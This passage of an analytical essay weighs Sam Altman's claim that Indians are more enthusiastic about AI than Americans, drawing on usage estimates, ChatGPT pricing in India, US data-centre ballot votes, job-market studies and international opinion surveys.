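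If India's adoption rate is near the average for the Global South, it is about half the American rate. But India has roughly 980 million people of working age and the United States has roughly 220 million, so at these rates India would have almost 160 million AI users, more than twice the American total of about 73 million.

The American number looks much too low, however. Microsoft's rate for the first quarter implies 69 million working-age users of any AI tool, but OpenAI's February ranking implies more than 100 million Americans using ChatGPT alone every week. Teenagers and retired people can't plausibly make up the whole difference. Microsoft may be missing many users, or OpenAI may be counting many people twice. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* acknowledges that "no single metric is perfect". Its estimates are probably more useful for comparing countries than for counting users.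 Even the comparison is shaky for India, because the method depends heavily on an adjustment for mobile phones there.

Sensor Tower's estimates show an even wider gap in use per head. *ChatGPT 月活突破 10 亿创史上最快增长，Sensor Tower 发布最新数据* (钟, 2026) reports its June 2026 estimates of monthly ChatGPT users as about 250 million in the United States and 180 million in India, or 74 per cent of Americans and 12 per cent of Indians. The American share is hard to believe, since the population includes small children. If the United States was even roughly that far ahead in June, India either took the lead very recently or has users who come back more often.

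Despite these problems, both sets of estimates show a higher rate of AI use in the United States than in India, about twice as high in Microsoft's and about six times as high in Sensor Tower's. The gap between richer and poorer countries isn't closing. Between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, Microsoft's average rate rose from 24.7 to 28.8 per cent in the Global North and from 14.1 to 16.2 per cent in the Global South. People in faster-growing economies may be more receptive to AI, as Altman says, but that has not yet been enough for them to catch up.

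India is poorer than most of the countries Microsoft ranks, so 64th is a higher place than its income would suggest. This helps Altman's case, since enthusiasm could be part of the reason, but so could India's many English speakers, large software industry and very cheap mobile data.

### How ChatGPT became cheap in India

Before OpenAI made any special offer, Indians could already use the basic version of ChatGPT for free, and mobile data was cheap. They paid 9.2 cents per gigabyte and used 21 gigabytes a month on average, according to *India ranks 64th globally in AI adoption*, which cites Reuters. A month of data cost about $2.

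The cheapest paid plan used to be ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month, according to Inc42's *Jio Moment In AI Race?*. In August 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go at ₹399 a month, or about $4.50. At launch, Go included image generation, file uploads and message limits ten times higher than on the free plan, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*. Subscribers could pay through the instant payment system UPI, so they didn't need a credit card. OpenAI later expanded Go to 170 countries, exchange4media reports.

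The free year followed on 4 November, and OpenAI did not say how long the offer would stay open. Twelve months at the normal price would have cost ₹4,788. Existing subscribers got the free year too. For those who had joined on the web or through Google Play, OpenAI automatically moved the next bill back by 12 months, according to BestMediaInfo's *Free ChatGPT Go in India* (2025).

Rival companies gave away more expensive plans through India's telecom companies. Google and Reliance, which owns the Jio mobile network, offered Jio customers 18 months of Google AI Pro. Bordoloi puts its value at ₹35,100, more than seven times that of the free Go year. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, made a similar deal with the Airtel network to give its Pro plan to hundreds of millions of subscribers. These bundles reach people who might not look for an AI subscription themselves, because they are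 already the phone company's customers.

OpenAI also supplies licences for ChatGPT Edu, its version for universities. Dhruvaraj reports more than 100,000 of them at institutions including the Indian Institute of Management in Ahmedabad and the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in New Delhi. These licences can't affect the ranking much. Even if each one had brought in a new weekly user, those users would make up about one in 2,000 of India's 200 million.

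Language could matter far more. Singh told The Economic Times that most of India doesn't use English as its main language, so OpenAI's real focus is on Hindi and regional languages. 杨 reports that Singh also mentioned voice features and products designed first for Android, with cheap phones in mind. These changes make ChatGPT easier to use. Someone who reads slowly, or who types awkwardly in English, can ask a question aloud.

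Most of the work on Indian languages is too recent to explain much of the growth so far. OpenAI was just introducing its Hindi voices, Neer and Leher, when Raji spoke to Business Standard in mid-October. He said the company still planned to extend voice to India's other major languages, at a pace that depends on the available training data. If language is a serious barrier, India's lead should widen as OpenAI adds them.

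### Did the offers bring in the users?

Basic ChatGPT is also free in the United States, so a zero price can't by itself explain why India overtook it. The free year of ChatGPT Go made only heavier use cheaper, and nobody needed it to become a weekly user. It could still have raised the number of weekly users, through publicity or by keeping people who would have given up after hitting the free plan's limits.

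The timing suggests that the offers were not the main cause. In June 2025, before Go existed, India already had the largest share of ChatGPT app installations, 13.7 per cent, according to Inc42. When Altman said in February 2025 that Indian users had tripled in a year, OpenAI's cheapest paid plan still cost $20.

Sensor Tower's download data show a similar pattern for AI apps in general. Indian downloads grew fastest in September and October 2025, when they were about 320 and 260 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to AIChief's *India's AI boom fuels user first strategy over revenue*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report. Growth peaked just before the free Go year began, so the free year is unlikely to have started the boom. Go was already on sale at ₹399, however, so a low price may have helped. Downloads also don't measure weekly users.

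India became the largest market for downloads of generative AI apps in 2025, with installations up 207 per cent, according to PoweredByAI's *India's AI boom pushes firms to trade near-term revenue for users* (2026). India accounted for about 20 per cent of global downloads and has about 21 per cent of the world's people outside China, so its download numbers are roughly what we would expect from population alone, without any unusual eagerness for AI.

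Rivals' offers also weaken the price explanation. If Indians chose a chatbot only by how much they got for free, many should have left ChatGPT for Google's much more valuable package. Some may have, and others may use both, but according to Singh, ChatGPT's Indian audience still doubled in 2026. Habit and a famous name could explain that growth just as well as enthusiasm could.

OpenAI sells Go in many countries, so it could separate the effects better by comparing India with those that had a similar price but no free year. If weekly use grew just as fast in those countries, the free year added few users. If it grew faster in India in the months after November 2025, the offer probably caused much of the increase.

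### What Indians pay

India accounted for about 20 per cent of generative AI app downloads but only about 1 per cent of in-app purchases, according to Sensor Tower. Revenue per download was therefore about one twenty-fifth as high as in the rest of the world. The data cover all generative AI apps and exclude subscriptions bought on the web, so India's share of ChatGPT's revenue could be higher or lower than 1 per cent, but it would have to be many times higher to approach India's share of users.

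AIChief reports that ChatGPT's app revenue in India fell by 33 per cent in November 2025 and by another 32 per cent in December, a combined drop of more than half. OpenAI had just postponed many existing subscribers' bills by a year, so revenue would have fallen even if all of them had been happy to keep paying. The drop therefore doesn't prove that Indians stop paying as soon as they can.

Singh, who wants to turn more Indian users into subscribers, said in early November that he expected announcements about UPI and payments within weeks, but gave no details. Go launched with UPI payments, so people without credit cards could already subscribe. Easier payment can therefore have only a limited effect, and the harder task is to persuade people that Go is worth ₹399 when the basic product is free.

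Advertising lets OpenAI earn money from free users without persuading them to subscribe. OpenAI shows its Indian advertisements to logged-in adults and expected more than 50 brands to take part in the first week, in August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads To India* (2026). Raji told Business Standard that advertising can help support the free tier. If advertising covers the cost of serving free users, OpenAI can keep them indefinitely, and India's lead won't depend on subscriptions.

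OpenAI introduced advertisements later in India than in many other countries, even though India was its second-largest market by users at the start of the year. It began testing them in the United States in February and reached 31 European countries before India. exchange4media offers two possible reasons. One is that the system has to use conversations that mix English, Hindi and other languages to work out what people might buy, when users' spending power differs greatly between Mumbai and Meerut. The other is that advertisers generally pay less to reach an Indian than someone in a richer country. Both are plausible, and the second fits the subscription data.

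### The end of the free year

On 3 November, the day before the first free years began to run out, Business Today's *Your free ChatGPT Go year may end soon* (2026) warned readers to check their renewal dates. OpenAI does not seem to have extended the offer for everyone. On 1 December, Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026) still reported that Go would renew at ₹399 a month unless the user cancelled.

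Some people who try to cancel have reportedly received a better offer of ₹99 a month for three months. According to Kanchwala, users say they got it by giving price as their reason for leaving and naming Google's Gemini as the service they would use instead. OpenAI has not said whether this is a test or a deliberate attempt to keep subscribers, or how it decides who is eligible. The 75 per cent discount suggests that the company expects price to matter to people who are about to leave. If OpenAI chose the recipients at random, it could learn a lot by comparing them with people who saw only the full price.

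OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people stayed or paid. Early numbers would be misleading anyway, because the plan renews by default and some people will pay for a month or two before they notice. The ₹99 deals that began in November end in February 2027, so a reasonably reliable count of Indians who choose to pay full price is unlikely before next spring, or until later for those who joined well after the offer opened.

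Even a large number of Go cancellations would be weak evidence about India's place in the ranking, because someone who cancels goes back to the free plan and still counts as a weekly active user. A fall in weekly users after the free years end would be much stronger evidence, because it would mean that Go's extra features had been keeping people on ChatGPT.

Cancellations would not show that Indians lack enthusiasm either. A year of Go costs about $54, or roughly 2 per cent of India's annual output per person. The same share of US output per person would be over $140 a month, and plenty of Americans who love ChatGPT would cancel at that price. But if a large proportion of Indian subscribers kept paying after several full-price bills, that would be good evidence that they valued the product highly.

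### OpenAI's reply

Singh attributes India's growth to people finding relevant and serious uses for ChatGPT. That explanation is compatible with the argument from price, because people use a product when its value to them outweighs the money and effort it requires. A free plan lowers the price, Hindi voices reduce the effort, and a better model raises the value.

Usefulness explains why people keep using ChatGPT better than it explains why India has more users than the United States. ChatGPT is useful to Americans too, and a larger share of them use it. Singh's explanation can account for India's faster growth only if ChatGPT became more useful to Indians than to Americans over the past year, or if Indians were slower to discover what it could do.

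An Indian student in a small town who can't afford a tutor may gain more from a free chatbot than an American student who already has good teachers. But OpenAI can't yet show how large such gains are. Raghav Gupta, who runs its education work in India and the Asia-Pacific region, told Dhruvaraj that its larger university partnerships there are too new for anyone to judge their long-term effect on learning.

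## The case for being wary of AI, in America and in India

Altman partly blames the AI industry for American pessimism about AI, saying it has explained the benefits badly. But many Americans are wary for reasons that a better explanation wouldn't remove. A company may want to build a data centre (a warehouse full of the computers that run AI models) beside their town, and they expect to help pay for it through their electricity bills. Or they may have a daughter with an accounting degree who can't find a first job. People can object to these things without lacking ambition or having any opinion on whether AI will cure diseases.

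### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on restricting data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against the data centres in 40, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). In the exception, Harwood, North Dakota, voters only rejected an extra review of industrial projects, which wasn't much of an endorsement of data centres.

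Ohio held 21 of the votes. In Piqua, a city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it. The site could draw up to 1.4 gigawatts, well over a hundred times as much as all the homes in Piqua, based on the American average of about 1.2 kilowatts per home. The city also banned all data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Four other Ohio communities banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts, roughly the demand of 20,000 homes.

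Trapnell reports that voters worry about electricity, water, land and noise, though data centres can also bring jobs and property tax. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, connects the votes to anger over utility costs and pollution, and adds that Black environmental organizers have waged this fight for years. People who campaign about the air near their homes can become pessimistic about AI without hearing AI executives talk about extinction.

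The fear about bills is reasonable, but a data centre can also lower its neighbours' bills. The utility may have to build power plants and lines to serve it, and regulators often let the utility recover such costs from all its customers. On the other hand, the data centre buys so much electricity that the utility can spread its existing costs over more sales. Suppose everyone pays the same rate, the utility's yearly costs are C and its yearly sales are Q. If the data centre adds ΔC to the costs and ΔQ to the sales, the price goes up when

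ΔC / ΔQ > C / Q.

The table applies this to an invented utility.

| Situation | Yearly costs | Yearly sales (kWh) | Price per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $1.0 billion | 10 billion | 10.0 cents |
| Data centre opens, new equipment costs $400 million a year | $1.4 billion | 15 billion | 9.3 cents |
| Data centre opens, new equipment costs $700 million a year | $1.7 billion | 15 billion | 11.3 cents |
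| Utility builds the $400 million equipment, data centre never opens | $1.4 billion | 10 billion | 14.0 cents |

Residents do worst when the utility builds equipment for a data centre that never opens. A contract that makes the operator pay for the equipment even if it goes unused would remove most of that risk.

The votes show that residents oppose data centres, but they don't measure whether data centres cause harm. Where none has been built yet, residents are predicting how one would affect them. They can check this prediction much more easily than most predictions about AI, because Ohio already has more than 200 working data centres and they can ask people who live near one.

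Texans have also argued about public money for data centres. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, cites an estimate by the research group Good Jobs First that the state's sales tax exemption for data centres is approaching a projected $3.3 billion, or a little over $100 per Texan. The exemption costs the state less than that if some of the data centres would have gone elsewhere without it. Matthew Rodriguez, who co-founded a community group in El Paso, says rural voters noticed that the people "who are closing our schools" were giving billions to data centres. Democrats who campaigned against the build-out won the governor's races in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, but Greg Abbott, the Republican who lost in Texas, had himself told the state's environmental regulator in September to halt data centre permits.

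Local measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry, so 40 out of 41 exaggerates the national mood, though probably not by much. Stanciuc cites an NBC News exit poll in which 76 per cent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

A better objection is that these votes were about data centres, not AI itself. Someone can use ChatGPT every day and still not want the computers next door, just as people who fly often don't want to live beside a runway. That is fair, but it also weakens Altman's contrast between the two countries. The noise and the power lines are in Ohio, while people anywhere can use the models, and American data centres presumably often process Indians' questions. Some of the difference in mood may come from where the data centres are.

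If so, public opinion in India could change as the country builds its own data centers. Even the first stage of OpenAI's project with the Tata Group will need four times as much power as those four Ohio communities allow.

### Jobs that nobody got

Lost jobs are harder to see than data centres, especially when employers haven't dismissed anyone. In *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, published in November, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the non-profit RAISE US estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if their number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, show about 31.9 million actual jobs, against 33.4 million if the earlier trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, so the other 800,000 are jobs that employers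 would have added under the old trend but never created. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period.

AI is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall. In April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old, and few employers could have reorganized their offices around it. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may also have contributed. Office work might also have grown more slowly than before 2019 even without chatbots. The report's subtitle, which begins "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", is therefore too strong.

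It is hard to guess the direction of any bias. Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that RAISE US began with more than $500 million for education and training. That funding gives it a reason to emphasize the need for retraining, but its partners include Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, which would presumably rather not see AI blamed.

There is better evidence that AI has hurt young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and finds no sign of widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations where AI can do much of the work was 19 per cent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. If the less exposed group had grown from 100 jobs to 110, the exposed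 group would have gone from 100 to about 89. The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring and is concentrated where people mostly use AI to replace human tasks. Employment is flat or rising where AI mostly helps people do their work.

The gap remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and control for exposure to interest rates, so those factors can't fully explain it. But it shrinks when they control for education, and part of it emerged before generative AI. They present their results as early warnings, not as proof that AI caused the gap.

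Even if AI caused the entire gap, it would explain only part of the 1.5 million missing jobs, because experienced workers show no comparable gap. People aged 22 to 25 probably hold fewer than a tenth of white-collar jobs, or about three million. If all of those were in exposed occupations, a 19 per cent gap would come to roughly 750,000 jobs, and the real number must be much smaller.

Larry Fink, head of the investment firm BlackRock, feared that this year's graduates could have their highest unemployment rate in years. Fairlie and Wu (2026), who quote him in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the US government's monthly household survey to compare recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 with older graduates and with young people without degrees. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly relative to either group, even when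 they also counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

Both studies can be right, because a graduate who wanted to be a junior analyst and now works in a shop isn't unemployed, even though an employer has hired one fewer analyst. This is a loss for the graduate, though a much smaller one than unemployment.

The evidence on pay is more confusing. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found that real wage growth fell by 6.7 per cent after 2023 in the occupations where people use AI most, with no detectable effect on employment. It put the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the reverse, that employers adjusted jobs rather than base pay. The Apollo study doesn't separate young workers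 from others and ends six months earlier, which may explain some of the conflict. Until someone resolves it, critics of AI shouldn't cite the two results as if they supported each other.

Workers report less harm when asked directly. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned a survey of 1,250 American workers this summer, and about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Three times as many credited AI with a promotion or other advancement. But the survey would miss most of the harm that the payroll records suggest, because people who were not hired in the first place have no lost job to report.

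The most alarming numbers are forecasts. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) takes its headline from one of three scenarios for the American job market from Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a less alarming study from the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that 11 million Americans in declining occupations may need new kinds of work over the next decade, with a range of 6 to 16 million, although the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces. Only about one in seven of those workers could move with little or no retraining. Neither forecast is evidence that anything has happened, so McKinsey's figures should not be added to the 1.5 million.

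### India's jobs depend on foreign clients

More than five million Indians work in technology and outsourcing, many of them writing software or answering calls for companies abroad. When an American bank gives that work to an AI model, the lost job may be in Hyderabad and won't appear in American payroll records. Indian workers can't protect themselves from this by refusing to use ChatGPT.

Indian outsourcing firms also look exposed to the pattern that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, because they hire large numbers of new graduates for routine work. Such a firm can shrink quickly without dismissing anyone. If it has 100,000 staff and 15 per cent leave each year, it has to hire 15,000 people a year to stay the same size. If it hires only 5,000, its workforce shrinks by a tenth in a year, and the people harmed are students who never got an offer. Campus recruitment would therefore fall well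 before layoffs rose.

All this is an inference from American data and from the way the industry works, and not a measurement of Indian losses.

On a visit to New Delhi in February, Altman told The Indian Express that it was "useless to pretend there won't be a big change" in jobs, according to Northeast Herald's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman says AI will reshape jobs* (2026). He thought the change would come more slowly than some in the AI industry predict, and that people would eventually find new things to do. He did not single out coding jobs, but when he listed skills that would stay valuable, he named fluency with AI tools, adaptability and understanding what people need, and left out programming. On the same visit he announced that weekly Indian users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had quadrupled in two weeks.

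Fore (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z* that by October Altman was advising young workers in general to start businesses. That advice is hard to follow for a student whose parents borrowed money for an engineering degree so that the family would have one steady salary.

Altman also told The Indian Express that people who panicked about jobs during the Industrial Revolution were "shockingly wrong". They were wrong about the world as a whole over two centuries, but Indian weavers did lose work. India was a major exporter of cotton cloth before British mills mechanized, and its weavers then lost most of their foreign customers and many at home. Colonial trade policy was partly to blame, so the parallel with software is loose. Still, this history shows that a technology can make the world richer while one country loses an industry, and that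 the benefits can take longer than a working life to arrive.

### Data and dependence

Indians who use ChatGPT for free may tell it about their symptoms, debts and family quarrels. OpenAI can train its models on chats from its consumer plans, including the free one, unless the user opts out. If few of these users subscribe, OpenAI will face more pressure to make money from their data.

Whether this is a bad trade depends on what the user shares. A student who asks for help with algebra reveals almost nothing, but someone who describes an illness reveals a lot, perhaps without realizing it. The data is certainly collected, but the harm is mostly a risk, such as a leak or advertising that exploits what a person has confided.

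Dependence on foreign models is also a risk, though not yet a measured harm. If Indian schools, hospitals and small firms organize their work around ChatGPT, OpenAI can raise the price, withdraw a model they rely on or change what it will answer, and the American government could restrict access during a dispute. Amazon's cloud service can process requests to OpenAI's models inside India, 杨 reports. This can help with privacy rules and speed, but it doesn't give India control because OpenAI still owns the models.

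Universities that already have ChatGPT licences could deepen this dependence, because students who learn on one company's product often want it at work. But switching chatbots is much easier than switching payment systems or operating systems. Indian institutions could limit the risk cheaply by keeping their own records and regularly testing their work on other models, including one they can download and run themselves.

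### Could growth absorb the losses?

An optimist can accept most of this and still think that India will gain from AI overall. The five million people in technology and outsourcing are about 1 per cent of India's workers. If AI gives the other 99 per cent a decent tutor or a quick translation of a government form, their small gains could easily add up to more than large losses in those industries. But outsourcing matters more than its size suggests, because it pays well, earns foreign currency and has been one of the main routes into the middle class.

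A growing economy should also absorb displaced workers more easily. If demand for a kind of work grows by a fraction g, and AI reduces the labour needed for each unit of it by a fraction a, employment becomes

(1 + g) × (1 − a)

times its old level. Suppose AI cuts the labour in a software project by 30 per cent. If demand for software rises by 50 per cent, employment still grows by 5 per cent, but if demand rises by only 20 per cent, employment falls by 16 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the same technology could be frightening in a slow economy and harmless in a fast one.

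This works best for firms that sell to Indians. India's software exporters sell mostly to American and European companies, so it would take growth in foreign demand to protect their workers, and India's own 7 per cent growth does little for them directly. A fast-growing India will create other jobs, but many will be in construction, shops and transport, and a 22-year-old with a computer science degree may not see those as a replacement.

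## Whether Indians are more hopeful about AI than Americans

Surveys support Altman's description of Americans better than his description of Indians. Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI. Indians are much less worried, but in the best survey of both countries they were only slightly more excited than Americans. The polls in which Indians look far more excited mostly reached well-off people in cities.

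The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), has a chapter on public opinion that draws on three large international studies. Pew Research Center, a non-profit American research group, ran one, the polling company Ipsos ran another, and the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG ran the third. Their results for India differ considerably, largely because they interviewed different kinds of Indians.

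### Pew's question

Pew asked people in 25 countries whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) report in *How People Around the World View AI* that interviewers in India questioned a nationally representative sample of adults face to face in early 2025. In the United States, 5,023 adults answered in June 2025, nearly all of them online. They belong to a panel that Pew recruits by mailing invitations to randomly chosen home addresses, so nearly every American adult has some chance of being in it.

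| Answer | India, all adults | India, those who answered | US, all adults | US, those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned | 16% | 22% | 10% | 10% |
| Equally excited and concerned | 39% | 53% | 38% | 38% |
| More concerned than excited | 19% | 26% | 50% | 51% |
| No answer | 26% | | 1% | |

Americans were about twice as likely as Indians to be mainly concerned about AI, even counting only people who answered. But the share of Indians who were mainly excited, 16 per cent, was the median of the 25 countries, and the shares in Israel, Sweden and South Korea were higher. India is unusual because so few people there were mainly concerned, and only South Korea had a smaller share.

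Americans have become slightly gloomier since then. In June 2026, 52 per cent of 3,488 adults told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9 per cent that they were more excited than concerned, according to SSRS, the firm that runs Pew's American panel surveys. The concerned share was 37 per cent in 2021. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five recent surveys that worded the question differently, and all five found more negative views than positive ones.

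### People with no opinion

A quarter of the Indians in Pew's survey gave no answer, which makes the raw percentages misleading. Suppose that of 100 people in one country, 20 are concerned about AI, 40 have other views and 40 give no opinion. Then 20 per cent of everyone surveyed is concerned, but 33 per cent of those with a view are. If all 100 people in a second country give an opinion and 33 are concerned, the raw percentages make that country look much more worried, even though concern is about as common among people with a view in both countries.

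Neither method is always right. If people give no answer because they have never thought about AI, they are unconcerned, and the 20 per cent figure fairly describes the country. But it would be odd to call these people hopeful.

In Pew's data, leaving out people who didn't answer reduces the gap in concern between the two countries from 31 points to 25. Even if every Indian who didn't answer were more concerned than excited, the Indian total would be 45 per cent, still below the American 50 per cent.

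A more serious problem is that many Indians who did answer knew little or nothing about AI. Only 46 per cent of Indian adults said they had heard or read at least a little about it, compared with 95 per cent of Americans. Yet 74 per cent of Indians said how it made them feel, so at least 28 per cent of Indian adults, or nearly two in five of those who answered, gave a feeling about AI without having reported hearing of it. The previous question had described AI as something designed to learn human tasks, such as recognizing speech or pictures, which gave people who knew nothing else about it little reason to be alarmed.

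The gap also remains among people who had heard of AI. Even if all the mainly concerned Indians were among the 46 per cent who had heard of it, they would make up 41 per cent of that group, and the true share is probably lower. Among Americans who had heard of AI, at least 47 per cent were mainly concerned. These limits are close enough that sampling error could account for the difference, but both assume the worst possible case for Altman.

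People may also give more cheerful answers to an interviewer in person than they would online, which would make Indians look less worried than they are. This probably doesn't explain much of the difference, because Pew also interviewed Brazilians face to face, and 48 per cent of them were mainly concerned about AI.

The number of people who say "don't know" can also change a lot from one survey to the next. For this reason, Pew Research Center (2026) warns that some of its 2023 Indian data are not comparable with its latest survey. Small changes in Indian survey results over time are therefore weak evidence of a real shift in opinion.

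### Surveys of richer Indians

Ipsos asks people whether they agree that "products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous" and, separately, whether these make them excited. In March and April 2025, it surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries. In India, 65 per cent were excited and 66 per cent were nervous, according to Apeejay News, so at least 31 per cent agreed with both statements. Ipsos (2025) described Indians as excited and nervous "in equal measure".

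On this question, the share of Indians who said they were nervous was above the worldwide average of 52 per cent. That share had risen by 14 points in a year, which Stanford HAI calls the sharpest rise in any country surveyed, while the share who were excited rose by only 2. This can be consistent with Pew's finding that few Indians are mainly concerned. Someone who agrees with both of Ipsos's statements would probably tell Pew that they were equally excited and concerned, as most of the Indians who answered Pew did.

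The next year Indians looked much more hopeful. Ipsos's AI Monitor report on India (2026) found that nearly 80 per cent were excited and 63 per cent anxious, and that 80 per cent thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. But the results came from 1,000 online interviews with people Ipsos calls "affluent Indian online consumers". They belonged to "NCCS A", the top band of a scale that Indian market researchers use to rank households by education and possessions.

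Agency Reporter describes a broader Ipsos sample in India of about 2,200 people from the top three social classes in towns and cities, some 1,800 of whom gave face-to-face interviews. If Ipsos used that design in 2025, part of the jump in excitement from 65 to almost 80 per cent could come from interviewing richer people. The jump is not good evidence of a national change in mood.

The same problem affects direct comparisons with the United States. Ipsos (2026) reported in June that 71 per cent of Indians, but only 34 per cent of Americans, thought AI's benefits to society far outweighed its environmental costs. Ipsos considers its American samples representative of adults under 75, but its Indian respondents are prosperous and urban, so the 37-point gap reflects differences in class as well as country.

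Asking identical questions in both countries doesn't make the samples comparable. Ipsos (2026) surveyed adults in 21 countries for Google in September and October 2025, about 1,000 in most of them. It drew its American respondents from a panel recruited at random from home addresses. In India it used ordinary online panels and "river sampling", which invites people to take a survey while they browse other websites. People who are never online can't be in such a sample, and people who are rarely online are unlikely to be.

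Greece shows how much a poll's results can depend on how often its respondents go online. In Pew's survey, 47 per cent of Greek adults were mainly concerned about AI, one of the highest shares in the survey. The share was 20 per cent among Greeks who are online almost constantly and 52 per cent among those who go online less often. That 32-point difference is larger than the gap between India and the United States. A pollster who recruited only the heaviest internet users would conclude that Greeks were about as unconcerned about AI as Indians.

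### AI at work

The Melbourne and KPMG study surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries. More than 80 per cent of employees surveyed in India said they intentionally used AI at work regularly or semi-regularly, compared with 58 per cent worldwide and about half in most of North America and Europe.

This can't be true of Indian workers in general. India has roughly 500 million of them, so 80 per cent would be 400 million people, about twice the highest reasonable estimate of ChatGPT's weekly users there. Many Indians work on farms, on building sites or in small shops, and few of them answer online surveys about their employer's AI policy. The finding better describes office workers who are already comfortable online.

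*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, found that 76 per cent of respondents in India were willing to trust AI and 90 per cent accepted or approved of it, while 22 per cent thought the risks outweighed the benefits. The 22 per cent is close to the 19 to 26 per cent of Indians who were mainly concerned in Pew's survey. The two surveys had very different wording and samples, so the similarity could be a coincidence, but it makes it harder to argue that Pew missed a large group of worried Indians.

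Stanford HAI notes that the differences between countries in this study remain after the researchers control for age and education. But controlling for education only compares Indian graduates who join online panels with American graduates who do. It can't show what graduates who avoid online surveys think, let alone people with no internet connection.

Online surveys may still reflect how ChatGPT's Indian users feel about AI better than Pew's survey does. Those users are all online, so they probably resemble Ipsos's panel of connected city people more than they resemble the average Indian. A fair comparison would then be with similar Americans, but these studies compare them with Americans in general.

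A few other polls had similar results. YouGov asked people in 17 markets how they felt about AI's rise. 30 per cent of Indians said they were excited, against 7 per cent worldwide, while 26 per cent of Americans said they were concerned. In a poll by the research firm Public First, the United States and Canada were, on balance, the most negative about whether AI would make society better, according to GZERO Media (2026).

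### Age

Age explains very little of the gap between Indians and Americans. The typical Indian is about ten years younger than the typical American, and younger people are less worried about AI in most countries. But in Pew's 2025 survey, 47 per cent of Americans under 35 were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 54 per cent of those aged 50 and over. If every American had the opinions of the youngest group, the national figure would fall by only three or four points.

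Japan and South Korea also have much older populations than India, but only 28 per cent of people in Japan and 16 per cent in South Korea were mainly concerned. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) describes rising concern among young Americans, who should be the most enthusiastic if youth were the reason, so age may soon explain even less.

### Growth and wealth

India fits Altman's idea that people in faster-growing economies are more receptive to AI, but other countries in Pew's survey don't fit it well. Indonesia's economy has grown by about 5 per cent a year while Germany's has barely grown, yet 32 per cent of Indonesians and 29 per cent of Germans were mainly concerned about AI. Japanese people were also less worried than Indonesians, though Japan's economy has grown slowly for decades.

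A country's wealth is a better guide than its growth to how hopeful its people are about AI. Using the same Pew data, Economics Observatory found more pessimism in richer countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that concerns were also especially widespread in high-income countries in Pew's 2026 study of 37 countries. Gallup surveyed 37 countries this year too, and found what it calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) explains that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future.

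The link between a country's wealth and its concern about AI has large exceptions, though. South Korea is rich but was the least concerned country in Pew's 2025 survey, and Brazil was almost as worried as the United States despite being far poorer.

*Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed. If most of the world is positive on balance, American pessimism needs much more explanation than Indian optimism. Pew's headline a few days earlier was much gloomier, but it was about how people expected AI to affect jobs.

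Economics Observatory also found that the other English-speaking countries were almost as sceptical as the United States. Concern in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom was above the 25-country median of 34 per cent. This fits Altman's complaint about the AI industry's gloomy messages, since Americans and other English speakers hear those messages first. His complaint does less to explain why Italians, Greeks and Brazilians, few of whom follow American podcasts, were about as worried as Americans.

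### Trust in government

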